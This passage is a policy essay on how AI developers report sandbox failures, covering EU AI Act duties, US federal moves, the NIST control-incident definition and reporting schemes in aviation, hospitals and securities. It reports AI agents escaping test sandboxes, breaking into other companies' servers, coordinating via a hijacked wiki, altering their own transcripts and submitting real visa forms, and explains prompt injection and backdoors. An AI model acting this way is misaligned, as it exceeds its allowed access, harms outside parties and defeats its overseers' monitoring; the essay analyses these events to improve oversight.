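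Küsters wants the Commission to settle the matter through the Code, guidance or a dedicated procedure for tests. Until it does, developers have a respectable legal argument for not reporting. That argument would be strongest for unreleased models, which governments know least about.

### What followed OpenAI's notification

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly. If the officials were right, OpenAI contacted the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to the intrusion, well inside the Code's five-day limit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. It is less clear whether the first contact was a formal report or only a briefing.

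OpenAI notified the Commission of the breach before the Commission could impose fines, so the company was not trying to avoid an immediate penalty. It may have wanted a good relationship with an authority that was about to gain that power. It may also have thought that the Commission should not learn of the breach from the newspapers.

The notification did little to inform anyone outside the Commission. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reported on 25 August that no European authority had yet said publicly that it had been notified of any of the summer's incidents, although officials had told reporters in July that one had been notified.

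The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of either set.

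Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests and that the Commission was investigating both companies over their agents' attacks. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays this account but adds that The Next Web had not verified it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the same day that the AI Office had sent requests, again without naming anyone. She had told a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic of the requests was whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of.

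The word "insufficient" described documents that the companies had volunteered, and the published accounts do not show that OpenAI's formal report on the breach was among them. An official who receives a short first report will usually want to know more, especially about an event of this size. A follow-up request is part of how a reporting system should work and need not be a punishment for reporting.

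Mondaq explains that the AI Office can fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information, and can run its own evaluation of a model if the developer's answers are inadequate. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that the Office can ask for corrective measures. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx reported no finding that the companies had broken the AI Act and no sanctions. The unit that enforces the Act had only about 36 people, according to The Next Web, so the investigations may be slow.

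Martino Lena doubts that access to documents will be enough. Developers still decide, partly by their own criteria, what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act does not require them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would leave developers free to choose but make the choices visible. For sandboxes, this might mean asking a developer how many alerts it tolerates before stopping a test.

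### The failures OpenAI apparently did not report

OpenAI behaved differently when the harm was less obvious. In September, independent security researchers reported that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

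Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article concedes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be. If OpenAI's account is right, the RubyGems episode was probably not a serious incident on any reading. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted attack that did no damage would be hard to fit into the definition in Article 3(49).

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the incident in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Asked about the wiki, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to an AFP report in The Standard. The Next Web took this to mean a report on the wiki, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Euractiv is probably right, since its account is later and more specific, and Regnier's words could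 also refer to the earlier report on Hugging Face. Regnier would not give the date the report arrived, which might have settled the question.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly, since it reported its most serious known incident and apparently not the milder ones. OpenAI may instead have been slow to find or understand the milder ones. Outsiders brought both to public attention, and the European duty gave the public no earlier warning. Fischer and Presta write that companies decide how, when and what to report after a breakout. That seems to be true in Europe too for anything short of a major attack.

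OpenAI did this despite a potential fine much larger than California's. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives a maximum of €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company turning over €20bn, that is €600m. If reporting a failure cost such a company €5m, a 0.9 per cent chance of the maximum fine would make reporting cheaper than silence. But a company that believes the Act doesn't cover its failure will put the chance lower, however large the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

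A large fine could also discourage developers from searching for failures. Article 55 of the Act partly prevents this by requiring them to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. An AI Office lawyer could argue that a developer with no monitoring breaches this requirement. It is much less certain that developers must search old test records, as Anthropic did.

The AI Office has made it somewhat riskier for developers to leave incidents unreported by giving insiders a way to report them. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a model's developer can write to the Office and answer its follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. An employee of an outside firm that builds sandboxes could use the inbox, whereas California's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors.

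Victims have fewer ways to complain. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, and a separate channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The moderator of a hijacked wiki could use neither to complain about a model provider, though she could still write to the AI Office.

### How far the case supports either side

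OpenAI's notification fits the supporters' prediction about doubtful cases. The company had good arguments that it had no duty to report to the AI Office, but it gave early notice instead of waiting for lawyers to settle the question. It then published its own account and, in August, a longer report. These events don't support critics who expect a confidential report to replace public disclosure.

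Critics can point to the investigation. OpenAI told the authorities more than the law clearly required, and within six weeks the AI Office had sent formal questions to leading developers, reportedly including OpenAI, which other companies will have noticed. The RubyGems and wiki cases both came to light in the weeks after the AI Office sent its questions, and they look like examples of the narrow reading that critics predict.

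But the requests are not evidence that reporting brought on the investigation. Both companies' attacks were public knowledge by late August, and the AI Office would probably have asked about them without hearing from either company first. There is also little reason to think the requests made OpenAI read the duty more narrowly afterwards. No one has shown that the agents' visits to RubyGems and the wiki did measurable harm, so a company could have left them unreported for the same reasons before the investigation. OpenAI's September disclosures also came with a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

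The duty may not have caused OpenAI's notification either. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and OpenAI was about to admit its part. A company in that position might brief a major regulator as a courtesy. Anthropic briefed the Commission too, although none of its victims had gone public.

California offers a rough comparison, since the same breach led to a report in Europe but did not have to be reported in California. The difference may be due to Europe's wider definition, its larger fine, OpenAI's signature on the Code, or the coming enforcement date, and one breach is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The Commission has the best evidence. If it published how many serious incident reports it receives, and when each developer discovered and reported the incident, outsiders could begin to see whether companies report less after an investigation than before it.

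## The US federal move from voluntary notice towards a duty

The US federal government warned companies about late reports before any general law required them to report. The EU, by contrast, had a reporting duty for a year before it could fine anyone for ignoring it.

As of early September, the federal government had neither issued the warning nor passed the law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final version of the Trump administration's AI framework included no process for public incident reporting. Congress had not settled what counts as an incident, how long an investigation should take or who should carry it out.

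### A demand with no law behind it

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" however capable the system. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications, the Force said that companies had a national security duty to report and remedy such incidents, and that doing so was not voluntary. The Axios story on the announcement specifies neither a way of checking compliance nor a penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays it.

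The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned companies that week that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of those leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The White House said attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Two days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Force, cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

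The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. If the count starts from its creation, as MeriTalk's account implies, they are due on 1 February 2027. Stan counts from 15 October, when the Force met and adopted its charter, so his deadline is 12 February.

The latest federal step concerns the voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that AI companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By then they are also to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". An independent committee of each company's board should meet by the end of January to review compliance.

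None of these steps requires a company to tell the government about a failure. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the Force, suggested in October that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. Even without legal force, the monitoring could help with sandbox failures, because companies have to detect an escape before they can report it.

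The Force's demand may still influence companies that have investigations pending or want government contracts. Nobody has defined its terms, so a developer can't read it narrowly, as OpenAI may have read the European duty, but also can't easily tell what would satisfy it. The Force wants companies to disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer puts it, and an official could count from the event or from its discovery. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's intrusion there. If the month OpenAI took to tell the government began when it discovered the intrusion, the intrusion had gone undetected for the other eight weeks or so, which prompt notice would not have shortened.

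A vague demand also lets officials choose whom to punish. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says some people in the administration have been extremely hostile to Anthropic and would probably use any discretion to extract political concessions from it. A company in that position might report everything to stay out of trouble, or keep its reports as short as possible.

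Clayton told his interviewer that he wanted the dialogue between government and companies to be "candid and comprehensive". He also said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". In the remarks MeriTalk reports, he did not mention a safe harbour, and companies are seldom candid with an enforcer that has not promised them any protection.

The Justice Department has since given companies another reason to be cautious about reporting incidents. On 5 November it announced its own AI task force, which will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement, develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, and serve as its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Incident reports will not necessarily go to prosecutors, but a company's lawyers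 will want to know whether they will before approving one.

### What the October practices count as an incident

The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, and included their own definition. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the main concern is unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, so the practices apply to the tests in which most of the failures of 2026 occurred.

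A control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits. Under the full wording, given in National Law Review, "one or more" agents may take part, and the limits may be "explicit or implicit" and include policies as well as technical barriers. The limits must be meant to define the task or keep it under human oversight. An event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a control near miss.

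In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble and no computer need be compromised, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident involves an attack on a computer system. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery in a way its operator did not allow.

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Under the practices, an agent therefore counts as instructed if it obeys a prompt injection, which is a command hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page. So does a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately built to misbehave when it receives a signal. Hoefer supports the distinction because somebody is trying to make the system misbehave in these cases, whereas nobody told it to in a control incident. The remedies also differ,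 since a developer can block a hostile web page but has to retrain or confine an agent that misbehaves without being told to.

The TechRadar article calls this exclusion a blind spot. A hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not a stranger planted the command. The exclusion also makes reporting harder, because someone has to find the cause of an event before classifying it. Suppose an agent reads a hundred web pages and then emails a company's customer list to a stranger. If one of those pages contained a hidden command, this was not a control incident, but someone has to find that page first. California's test of deception has the same problem. Michael's system could avoid it by accepting both kinds of event and sorting them later, and its planned scope suggests that it will.

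### Three events under the definition

The Hugging Face breach fits the definition fairly easily. OpenAI told its agents to break into the software in its test, but they also left the sandbox and entered another company's servers without being told to, which defeated explicit controls. Unlike California's law, the definition does not require proof that the agents deceived anyone or that the risk of catastrophe increased. OpenAI could have classified the event on 20 July, the day it linked the intrusion to its own agents.

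Whether the attack was "uninstructed" could still be disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in July to talk of rogue AI and lost control. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as blaming "faulty reward functions" in a system that was carrying out the task its developer had set. A reward function is the scoring rule that defines which results count as success during training. She may well be right about the cause, but the definition concerns actions rather than tasks, and OpenAI had not directed the attack, even though it had set the task.

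A subtler objection is that an "adversarial source" may have directed many of the agents, since they acted on what other agents had posted on the message board. This probably fails, because the definition covers "one or more" agents and nobody outside the group was giving them orders. The objection would be harder to dismiss if one company's agent had misled another company's.

The definition also covers some of the warnings that California's law leaves out. When OpenAI's agents gained forbidden internet access in May, they got past an explicit control without being told to. A developer might doubt that this was significant enough to be an incident, but it would then very likely be a near miss, given what an agent trained to hack could do with a connection. The agencies invite reports of both incidents and near misses, so the distinction matters little now. It would matter more if Congress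 required developers to report incidents but not near misses.

The case of an agent that submits a live form instead of a practice copy is less clear. Hoefer thinks Anthropic's visa case looks a lot like a control incident. Anthropic had told the model to work on the practice copy, so submitting the real form was uninstructed and went beyond the task. Whether it was significant depends on how it is judged. The consequences were trivial, since the State Department processed none of the applications and found its systems uncompromised, but the model's move from a rehearsal into a real government process was not trivial. National Law Review's account gives no threshold for "significant", and a company that would prefer not to report will tend to judge by consequences.

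OpenAI's test with Irregular, in which the model attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, is an even harder case. OpenAI's lawyer could say that the model followed the operator's instruction to attack a target of that name. An official could answer that everyone involved meant the fictional target, and that the definition covers implicit limits too. The agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which somewhat supports the official, though here the error was in the instruction itself. The dispute is over the word "uninstructed", because the definition does not specify whether to read an instruction by its wording or by what was intended.

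The definition also covers some events that are not sandbox failures. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* applies it to the July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the agents did not escape from anything but acted against real people in ways their operator had not intended. The article also warns that one company could call such an event a safety anomaly, another a cyber incident and a third a research artefact. The US definition gives companies a common term, but they are not required to use it.

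### Keeping the evidence

Much of the October document covers what a developer should be able to prove afterwards. National Law Review lists the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, sandbox and network logs, and actions the agent attempted but a control rejected. Near misses are likely to show up among the rejected actions, and a blocked attempt leaves nothing for an outsider to find.

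The logs should be time-stamped, complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and resistant to tampering, since the Hugging Face agents altered their own transcripts. Investigators should verify key facts with humans and cross-check them using models from a different family than the agent's. A second model can be misled as easily as the first, as Anthropic and METR both found when they used AI to read transcripts, so the human check may be the more valuable of the two.

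Hoefer notes that the practices also call for root-cause analysis and an after-action report. The developer should look for the same failure in similar agents. Before restarting, it should confirm that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. Senior leaders should let the work resume only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk.

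In early July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. Had it followed the October practices, it would have searched related agents and asked its leaders to accept the risk of restarting. The leaders handling the matter did not understand what the agents had been doing. Asking them to sign for the risk might have prompted someone to explain it to them, or they might have signed without an explanation.

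The agencies also advise developers to recover from incidents during training in a way that neither rewards the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises an agent each time a monitor catches it using the internet, the agent may learn either to stay offline or to avoid the monitor.

Companies should then tell the people affected, including those whose systems the agent only passed through to reach a target. They should file any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The Vanguard USA adds that companies should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. A company that did all this would disclose far more than California's short form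 covers.

The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer sued over a breach might then have to explain why it had not kept proper logs. That would increase the legal risk of not knowing about breaches and remove one of the conditions that give companies a reason not to look for them.

The same lawyers note that the document does not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. They recommend that, where appropriate, a lawyer direct the investigation to preserve that protection. This is sensible advice for a client, but it is hard to reconcile with sending timelines and transcripts to everyone affected. Critics of a reporting duty can fairly cite it as a sign that companies will be careful about what they write down. However, the lawyers were advising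 on a voluntary document, so the fear of litigation behind their advice would exist without a duty.

### Bills in Congress and the future of the state laws

CNA reported in September on a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Because companies would have to report such behaviour whether or not it caused injury, the bill would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents researched how to alter the records of their actions.

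If evasion turned out to be the only test, however, the bill would miss a lot of misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the models behind its July cases never tried to conceal evidence, and the model that filed visa applications was apparently just finishing its task. A developer would also have to decide what its model was trying to do, which is what makes California's provision on deception so hard to apply. The October definition avoids most of these problems because it depends on what the operator had allowed.

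Senators are considering another approach, which would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence of their precautions. This approach and a reporting duty would work better together than apart, because a developer that never examines its transcripts has nothing to report but would struggle to show that it had been careful.

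According to Wiblin, a draft federal bill that he attributes to Anthropic would bar states from requiring AI companies to report incidents, publish their safety plans and tests, or obtain independent evaluations. This pre-emption of state law would undo most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, including the Californian one that Anthropic endorsed in 2025. Wiblin does not discuss whether the draft would replace them with a federal reporting duty, and the effect on disclosure depends heavily on that.

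Wiblin, a critic of the draft, objects mainly to its limits on who could stop a dangerous project. The federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. The secretary would need good evidence quickly, and incident reports are an obvious source. Because the draft would also remove state duties that might supply some of that evidence, it would need a strong reporting duty of its own.

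Wiblin reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded it could have handled the matter better, attributing the problem to communication. Anthropic says it will rewrite the language on pre-emption. As Wiblin understands the planned changes, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers have a way to shut models down. He does not list incident reporting among the powers states would regain.

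OpenAI made a reasonable case for one national rule when it opposed California's bill. Under such a rule, a developer would send one report instead of several, and officials would have comparable data, although the states' shared definition already saves companies some of the duplicate work.

Pre-emption would also stop the states from correcting their mistake. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations he had requested in a September executive order. They include expanding the reporting of safety incidents and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If Congress passed the draft as Wiblin describes it, California could no longer expand incident reporting.

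### How easily each kind of definition can change

Legislatures, agencies that make binding rules and agencies that give advice can revise their work at very different speeds, so how long an outdated definition stays in force depends on who wrote it.

| | Statute | Agency rule | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | A legislature, normally with the approval of the president or governor | An agency, within the powers a statute gives it | The agencies that wrote it |
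| Speed | California had recommendations but no amendment 120 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach | Usually many months, because the agency must publish a draft and consider comments | Five months from a NIST workshop to the October practices |
| What binds a developer | Penalties, such as California's fine of up to $1m per violation | Penalties that the underlying statute provides | Nothing directly, though contracts and courts may adopt it |
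| Example | The state definitions of a critical safety incident | The Securities and Exchange Commission's requirement that public companies disclose material cyber incidents within four business days | The definition of a control incident |

The agencies published their practices 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the White House had already asked NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to add AI to its guidance on incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. At the workshop in May 2026, NIST was still asking whether existing guidance was sufficient, and it proposed one line of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. The July breach gave the work on misuse and malfunction a much clearer subject. Legislation begun in May would probably still have been in hearings in October.

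Guidance can also go unrevised for a long time. NIST's main guide to handling computer incidents first appeared in 2004. Its second revision came out in 2012 and its third in 2025, 13 years later, according to Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to update the guide again and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Agencies can revise guidance quickly after an alarming event, but in quieter years they may neglect it as much as a legislature would.

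So the critics are largely right about statutes that spell out in detail what must be reported. Their objection is weaker against a statute that imposes the duty and leaves an agency to define its scope, which is roughly what Arnold and Llerena propose. The securities rule stays current in another way. It covers whatever is material to investors, without naming particular kinds of attack, so new kinds don't make it obsolete. The drawback is that the company decides what is material.

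Guidance is quicker to issue than a binding rule, but developers don't have to follow it. A developer that wants to keep a failure quiet can agree with the October practices and still send nothing to NIST. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the number of likely cases above 80. The second figure is an estimate by the executive who wrote the article, but if it is even roughly right, a good definition that nobody has to use will leave many failures unreported.

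The October definition may also become entrenched without any vote. National Law Review predicts that it will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that companies must hand over in lawsuits. For example, if a developer and a testing firm copy the 2026 wording into a five-year contract, the contract will keep that definition even if NIST improves it in 2027.

If the Force recommends a duty in February, the October definition will be the most convenient text for a bill. Congress may copy it, as New York and Illinois copied California's, without clarifying "significant" or "uninstructed". The federal definition was at least written after the Hugging Face breach and covers it, but if it became part of a statute, each later correction would require another act of Congress.

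## What happened to reporting in aviation, hospitals and corporate cybersecurity

If Congress requires AI developers to report misbehaviour, it can learn from older reporting schemes. Airlines, hospitals and listed companies have reported some of their failures for years, under rules that differ in who receives a report and what the sender risks. In aviation, the US government changed who received the reports but kept most of the other terms, which is about as close to an experiment on reporting as any of these fields offers.

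### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in northern Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

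The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, began collecting reports of near misses in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence (Reynard, *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). General Aviation News (2012) says that nobody submitted any reports, but *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) mentions a "light flow" of information, so there may have been a few.

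Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting to the FAA. In the 1960s and early 1970s the agency ran a supposedly cooperative study of near collisions, and contributors believed that it had manipulated or omitted their data. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information", according to an official quoted by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

In April 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting safety reports to NASA, which does research on aviation but cannot punish anyone. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The system's designers had expected about 2,000 a year, and Eisenbraun reports that it was soon getting more than 5,000.

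The FAA offered a waiver of discipline both before and after the change, so the waiver alone can't explain the difference. NASA's role was new, and so was the support of the pilots' and controllers' organisations, which agreed to recommend the system after the FAA made small changes, such as keeping airlines' names out of the data. These things happened together, and only once, but they suggest that pilots cared a great deal about who would read their reports.

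ASRS did not replace the duty to report accidents. Aircraft operators must still file any required accident or incident reports with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*. The NTSB investigates accidents but has no regulatory power.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

A pilot who reports to ASRS writes her name and address on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the form within five working days, and one may telephone her with questions. NASA then removes the strip and returns it to her as proof that she reported. Analysts also delete the names of people and companies. Reports that need fuller analysis go into a public database with these details removed, and NASA destroys the originals.

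She gets two kinds of protection. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use her report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. Lawyers call this use immunity. The FAA may still learn of the event from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. In that case it can find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
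- it involved no crime, accident or sign that she lacks the competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

If a pilot misreads a chart, flies 500 feet below her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA that week, she keeps her licence and pays no fine, even if the controller has reported her too. If she flew low on purpose to save time, the FAA can penalise her, but it still can't use what she told NASA. If the aircraft hit something, she has neither protection, because NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached.

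The waiver once covered everyone involved in an event, even if only one report was filed. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish it. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to take another 116 because of the waiver. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

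John Burton, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of the damage itself. In about 28 per cent of the halted cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. He blamed faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40 per cent.

The two sides compromised. The waiver now covers only the person who reports, who must prove having done so. Pilots' organisations had feared that reports would stop if the FAA withdrew the waiver, but they continued under the narrower version. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. Reynard's total of 297,000 over some 19 years averages about 1,300 a month.

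Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought that such a system might succeed without the waiver but that use immunity was essential. The history is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it, because the government never tried the system without any waiver. It also wrote use immunity into federal regulations in the same year that it narrowed the waiver, which may have reassured pilots who would otherwise have stopped reporting.

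### What the number of reports can and cannot show

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 39 per cent drop in 2020 reflected the pandemic, which had grounded much of the world's fleet, rather than a matching improvement in safety. When reports rose again, NASA called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be true, but a decline in safety could have produced the same figures.

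The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how often something goes wrong, because it doesn't count every event or every flight. Some pilots report out of public spirit, some report for the waiver of penalties, and others never report. ASRS analysts may telephone the reporter but may not check the account with anyone else.

The FAA's count of near collisions in the early 1980s shows that counts of reported incidents can be badly misleading. After a strike in 1981, the government dismissed three-quarters of its air traffic controllers, and the FAA often cited a fall in reported near collisions as evidence that flying was as safe as before. Moore (1987) describes in *Aviation Safety* how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions. Many of those reports had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA later raised its count from 286 to 475 for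 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and acknowledged that near collisions had been rising since the strike.

Even the corrected figures for near collisions were a poor measure of danger. Any incident that a pilot believed was a near collision counted as one, however far apart the aircraft were. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near collisions, more than in either of the previous two years, but the number of mid-air collisions was the second lowest in 20 years.

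The reports the FAA counted reflected on its own performance, so it had a reason not to look hard for missing ones. Wei and Heim find this conflict of interest in the literature on regulators generally, and count it as an argument for sending reports to a body that doesn't regulate. An AI regulator that had told the public its rules were working would have the same reason not to look hard for missing reports.

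ASRS works better as a source of warnings. When a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without identifying the reporter. In ASRS's first quarter, NASA sent 130 alerts, about 43 a month. NASA's totals imply about 26 a month between the end of 2023 and the spring of 2026, from well over 15 times as many reports.

That comparison gives some support to the worry that a low reporting threshold would overwhelm officials with reports, since most additional reports evidently don't reveal a new hazard that needs an alert. But they can still be useful. Reynard says his staff had stopped calling any report trivial, because several that looked unimportant could together point to a real problem. NASA also copes with the volume, which was about 408 reports every working day in 2023, and AI developers would be unlikely to produce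 that many.

Railways tried to copy ASRS, again with NASA receiving the reports. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's independence was therefore not enough to get companies to take part. Their participation matters because railway workers can use the rail version only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's approval.

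### Hospitals and the events nobody thinks to report

Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of events people report. One study that Wei and Heim cite puts the share at 91 per cent for collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Reporting in hospitals is much less complete, and a nurse who reports giving a patient the wrong dose has more to lose than a pilot who reports hitting a bird, who risks little.

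The Danish Act on Patient Safety, which took effect in January 2004, requires hospital staff to report adverse events and bars their employers, the health authorities and the courts from punishing them for reporting. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose must report it, but her report cannot be the reason for disciplining her. The authorities can still investigate if the patient complains.

The Act is a useful model for legislation but weaker evidence about behaviour. Denmark had no national reporting system before it, so there is no good baseline for the reports that followed. The duty to report and the protection for staff who reported also began on the same day, so even a large rise in reporting could not show which of them had persuaded staff.

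The United States has better evidence on how much harm hospital reporting systems miss. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published a study of harm to patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Reviewers identified harmful events from medical records and then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events.

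For about six in ten of all the events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. About a quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear might explain some of that quarter, but it is a less likely explanation for the larger group. A promise of immunity won't prompt a report from someone who doesn't realise she has anything to report. It also would not have changed the minds of the OpenAI staff who judged in June that the message-board alert was no reason to stop a test.

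CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that because the health sector relied on voluntary reporting, incidents were missed and researchers could not compare the data. The 14 per cent figure is consistent with that, but it concerns hospitals' internal reports. It doesn't show how many more events staff would have reported if the law had required it, since they would still have had to recognise them.

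Evidence from hospitals also gives some support to critics of mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim report that fear of exposure also affects an organisation's internal reporting when the government requires it to pass reports on with names attached. Part of the evidence is a 2005 survey of what hospital leaders expected to happen, which is weaker than a record of what staff did. But the danger is real for AI developers. If engineers know that every note they write about a sandbox may end up with an attorney general, some will write fewer, and the company will know less about its own tests.

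Medical device manufacturers must report malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, these mandatory reports make up 90 per cent of the agency's central database. The estimate doesn't measure how many malfunctions go unreported, but it does suggest that where companies hold the information, an authority that relied on voluntary reports would receive far fewer.

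### Companies that report to investors

The US rule on cyber incidents gives listed companies almost none of the protection that pilots have. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to disclose a material incident to investors, and therefore to the public, within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must decide this without unreasonable delay.

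*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete disclosure in a filing can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges. It counts 583 SEC enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year, though these covered much more than cyber incidents.

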